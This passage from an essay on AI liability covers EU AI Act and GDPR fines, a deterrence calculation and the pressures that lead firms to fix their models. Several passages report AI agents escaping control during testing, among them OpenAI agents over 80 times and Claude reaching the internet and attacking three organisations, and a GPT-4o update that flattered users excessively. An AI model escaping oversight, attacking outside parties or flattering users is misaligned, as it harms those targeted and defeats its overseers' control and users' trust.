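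These cases show how much governments depend on information from the firms they are investigating. California says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public information. Hugging Face could report the attack because it noticed it, but some of the other incidents may be unknown outside OpenAI. According to Axios, more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about Hugging Face, which should at least make destroying them riskier.

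Which cases governments bring also depends on staff and political will. The eight states used the same lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical, which makes suing a very large company cheaper for each state. Attorneys general are mostly elected, and a case about children's safety is more likely to attract voters' attention than one about return dates. Government suits may therefore address alarming harms that many people already know about more often than they address small errors that nobody claims for.

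In August Meta settled claims by nearly every state for $18 billion and stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. California's law against unfair business practices allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, with no limit based on the firm's revenue. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading statements about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. Per-violation penalties rise with the number of misleading statements, so they can track harm better than a single fine does. However, courts must decide what counts as one violation, as they had to with fingerprint scans in Illinois.

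### Fines under the EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict their sale, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The €15 million limit applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million, so a small developer could face a fine of much more than 3% of its turnover.

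The Act does not require a general-purpose model to give correct answers. Developers must document their models, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, require accuracy but have not yet taken effect. A developer whose model regularly misstates return policies may therefore not have broken any rule the Commission can currently enforce.

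The first enforcement cases are likely to concern the escaped agents. Anthropic has disclosed that its model Claude also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the Commission's AI Office was investigating both companies and that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January. On 4 December, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the companies' replies.

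The Act exempts research, which may cover the incidents because they happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the exemption applies, the companies would have broken no duty under the Act, even if the Commission detected the problem and had the staff and the will to pursue it.

### How large a fine would have to be

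Suppose a developer's errors cause $2 billion of unclaimed harm a year, and there is a 10% chance each year that a regulator fines the developer. By Polinsky and Shavell's formula, the fine should be $2 billion divided by 10%, or $20 billion. But if the developer's turnover is $50 billion, the Commission can fine it at most $1.5 billion.

The table compares this limit with two others, assuming the same 10% chance and the largest possible fine each time.

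| Limit on the fine | Largest fine | Average cost per year | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of turnover (AI Act) | $1.5bn | $150m | 7.5% |
| 4% of turnover (EU data protection law) | $2bn | $200m | 10% |
| 10% of turnover (UK consumer law) | $5bn | $500m | 25% |
| No limit, fine set at harm divided by chance | $20bn | $2bn | 100% |

Even if the Commission imposed the AI Act's largest fine every year, the fines would cover only three-quarters of the harm. They would be large enough on their own only if the unclaimed harm were below $150 million a year. But several governments can fine a developer for the same fault, and each may base its fine on worldwide turnover.

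How a fine affects spending also depends on what the developer must do to avoid it. A developer that can be sure of avoiding the $1.5 billion fine by obeying the rule will spend up to $150 million a year to comply. If the rule requires testing and alignment work, that is a substantial budget for it. If the rule mainly requires documents, the developer will spend the money on those, and the $2 billion of harm may hardly change.

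The Commission's power to restrict sales could be a greater threat. If the developer earns a fifth of its $50 billion annual revenue in the EU, a three-month ban would cost it $2.5 billion in sales. But a ban would also hurt customers who depend on the model, so the Commission may be reluctant to impose one except for serious dangers.

### The record of data-protection fines

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, has allowed fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover since 2018. Regulators have rarely fined the largest firms close to that limit. The record fine as of 2025 was €1.2 billion, which Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. That was about 1% of Meta's turnover the previous year. A fine at that rate would cost the developer in the example $500 million, or an average of $50 million a year, which is 2.5% of the harm.

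The law firm DLA Piper counted about €5.9 billion in GDPR fines by January 2025, after almost seven years of enforcement across Europe. A few very large fines against technology companies made up much of this total. Appeals can delay payment for years, and some firms may never pay. The Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024 for building a database of people's faces, and noted that earlier fines from other countries had not changed the company's conduct. Regulators cannot easily collect from Clearview because it has no office in the EU.

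The GDPR also covers some false AI output, because it requires firms to keep personal data accurate. In March 2025 the advocacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator that ChatGPT had described a man with no criminal record as having murdered two of his children. By then ChatGPT could search the web, and it no longer repeated the story. Italy's regulator had already fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, mainly over its use of personal data to train ChatGPT and its lack of age checks. OpenAI challenged the fine, which it said was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period in question.

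The €15 million fine was severe relative to OpenAI's Italian revenue, and might have made a small company leave Italy, but it was small relative to OpenAI's worldwide budget. The worldwide budget is the more relevant comparison for spending on reliability because developers improve one model for the whole world.

### What has led firms to fix their models

If liability were the main reason firms improve AI systems, changes should follow claims, and firms should work hardest on the errors that cost them most in court. The timing of known changes supports this weakly at best. Air Canada recorded its chatbot's error after a complaint and a year before the ruling. Character.AI restricted teenagers' access before it settled, but families had been suing it for about a year. OpenAI released its version for teenagers two months before the eight states sued, but after Florida and many families had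 done so. In the last two cases, lawsuits, publicity and concern for users all gave the company reason to act, and nobody outside can separate their effects.

Some changes needed no lawsuit. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it, because users complained that it flattered them excessively. The company said it had relied too much on users' short-term reactions and had not tested specifically for flattery before release. The episode shows that market pressure can quickly correct an error that millions of people notice at once, but a model that flattered users only slightly might have stayed in use.

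Investors can also react strongly to AI errors. In February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard included a false statement about a space telescope. Investors were also worried that Microsoft was overtaking Google, so the error does not account for the whole loss. But even a small part of that loss would exceed any known court award over a chatbot's false statement.

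Business customers also put pressure on AI firms, because errors often harm them directly. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, nearly a third of respondents said that inaccurate AI had caused problems for their organisation. Pieces had a commercial reason to advertise a low error rate to hospitals. Business customers can demand tests, negotiate a contract that makes the developer pay for errors or buy from someone else. They have less reason to do so when errors harm their own customers, who may never complain.

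Firms' public statements reveal little about how much each of these reasons matters. A company that delays a model over safety concerns will seldom say whether it feared lawsuits, bad publicity or the harm itself, since admitting a fear of lawsuits could help a claimant. Warnings about lawsuits in share-offering documents are also weak evidence, because lawyers write these documents to mention every serious risk and the warnings don't show how the company divides its budget.

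Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence law has pushed companies towards stronger testing and controls in computer security and can do the same for AI. Researchers could use the EU's new directive to test this kind of claim. From December 2026, it makes firms strictly liable for injuries that defective software causes but not for purely financial losses. If liability affects spending, developers should then reduce errors in medical advice faster than equally common errors in tax advice. They may do so anyway, because a dangerous medical answer attracts more publicity, so researchers would need to know how fast both error rates were falling before the directive applied.
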